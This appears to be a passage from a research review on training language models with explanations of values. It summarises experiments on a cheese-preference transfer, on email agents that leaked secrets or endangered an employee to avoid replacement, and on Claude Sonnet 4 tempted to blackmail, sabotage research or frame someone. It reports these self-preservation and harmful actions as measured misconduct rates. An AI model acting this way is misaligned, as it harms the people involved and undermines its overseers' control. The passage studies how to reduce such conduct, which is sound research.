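One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for America. Both copies were then trained on the same examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

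Among the studies here, this is the clearest case of a value spreading along a link in the training data, because the examples were identical and only the explanation differed. The result fits the account based on reasons. However, the documents also described the assistant's values, so each copy could have learned its broader value directly from them rather than through the cheese examples. One piece of evidence against this is that the documents alone had less effect than the documents and examples together. The examples apparently helped the copies apply the stated value.

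Li, Wichers and colleagues then tested whether a model working as a company's email agent would leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The training examples were ordinary single-turn conversations, so the email-agent setting was new to the model. Training on documents explaining why self-preservation can distort judgement, and then on examples, cut the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents lowered it to 48% and 14%. With far more of these examples, Qwen3-32B's rate also fell close to zero without any documents, so the explanations greatly reduced the data needed but weren't essential.

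To test whether giving reasons works better than giving more rules, the researchers expanded a set of five rules into two versions of equal length, one adding the reasons behind each rule and the other adding more specific rules. Both reduced misconduct, but adding reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to zero with reasons and to 2% with extra rules.

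*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples with and without reasons. The test scenarios tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
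| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 3% |

Training on examples of good conduct in situations nearly identical to the test had surprisingly little effect by itself. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Although much less like the test, these conversations worked as well as the best of the similar scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. Training the model to advise other people had improved its own choices.

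The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers with reasoning came from a model given extra instructions about how to respond and may have been better in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models, and skipping this step raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

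Some of the same group's results favour the speaker account. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to one character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the test. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining such methods, and their data doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better reasons rather than a better character.

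Training a model to reason more about ethics doesn't always improve it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about dilemmas from five ethical positions, including Kantian and utilitarian ones. A program checked that each dilemma was genuine, meaning that the person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. According to the paper's title, this kind of training makes models "decisive but pliable". This would hardly surprise pluralists, since a model that can give good reasons for either duty has no obvious reason to stand by one of them.

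### Written links and assumed links

None of these studies measured links between values in a model's pretraining text. Meinke and Evans, Li, Wichers and colleagues, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote connections into the fine-tuning data, so they know the connections were there. The educational control for insecure code did something similar on a small scale. The experiments on bird names, city names and sports teams relied on associations that the researchers assumed the model already had. Distance inside a model, shared lines and human personality correlations are substitutes for links, and each could have other causes.

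Even the researchers who wrote the links themselves did not vary the number of links. The cheese experiment could be adapted to do so. Researchers would keep the examples and the total amount of text the same, and vary whether the documents link affordability to two, twenty or two hundred other preferences. They would then test preferences that no document mentions, and train another copy of the model on neutral text to measure how much it drifts anyway. If a value with more links still spreads further after subtracting that drift, the difference can be attributed to the links.
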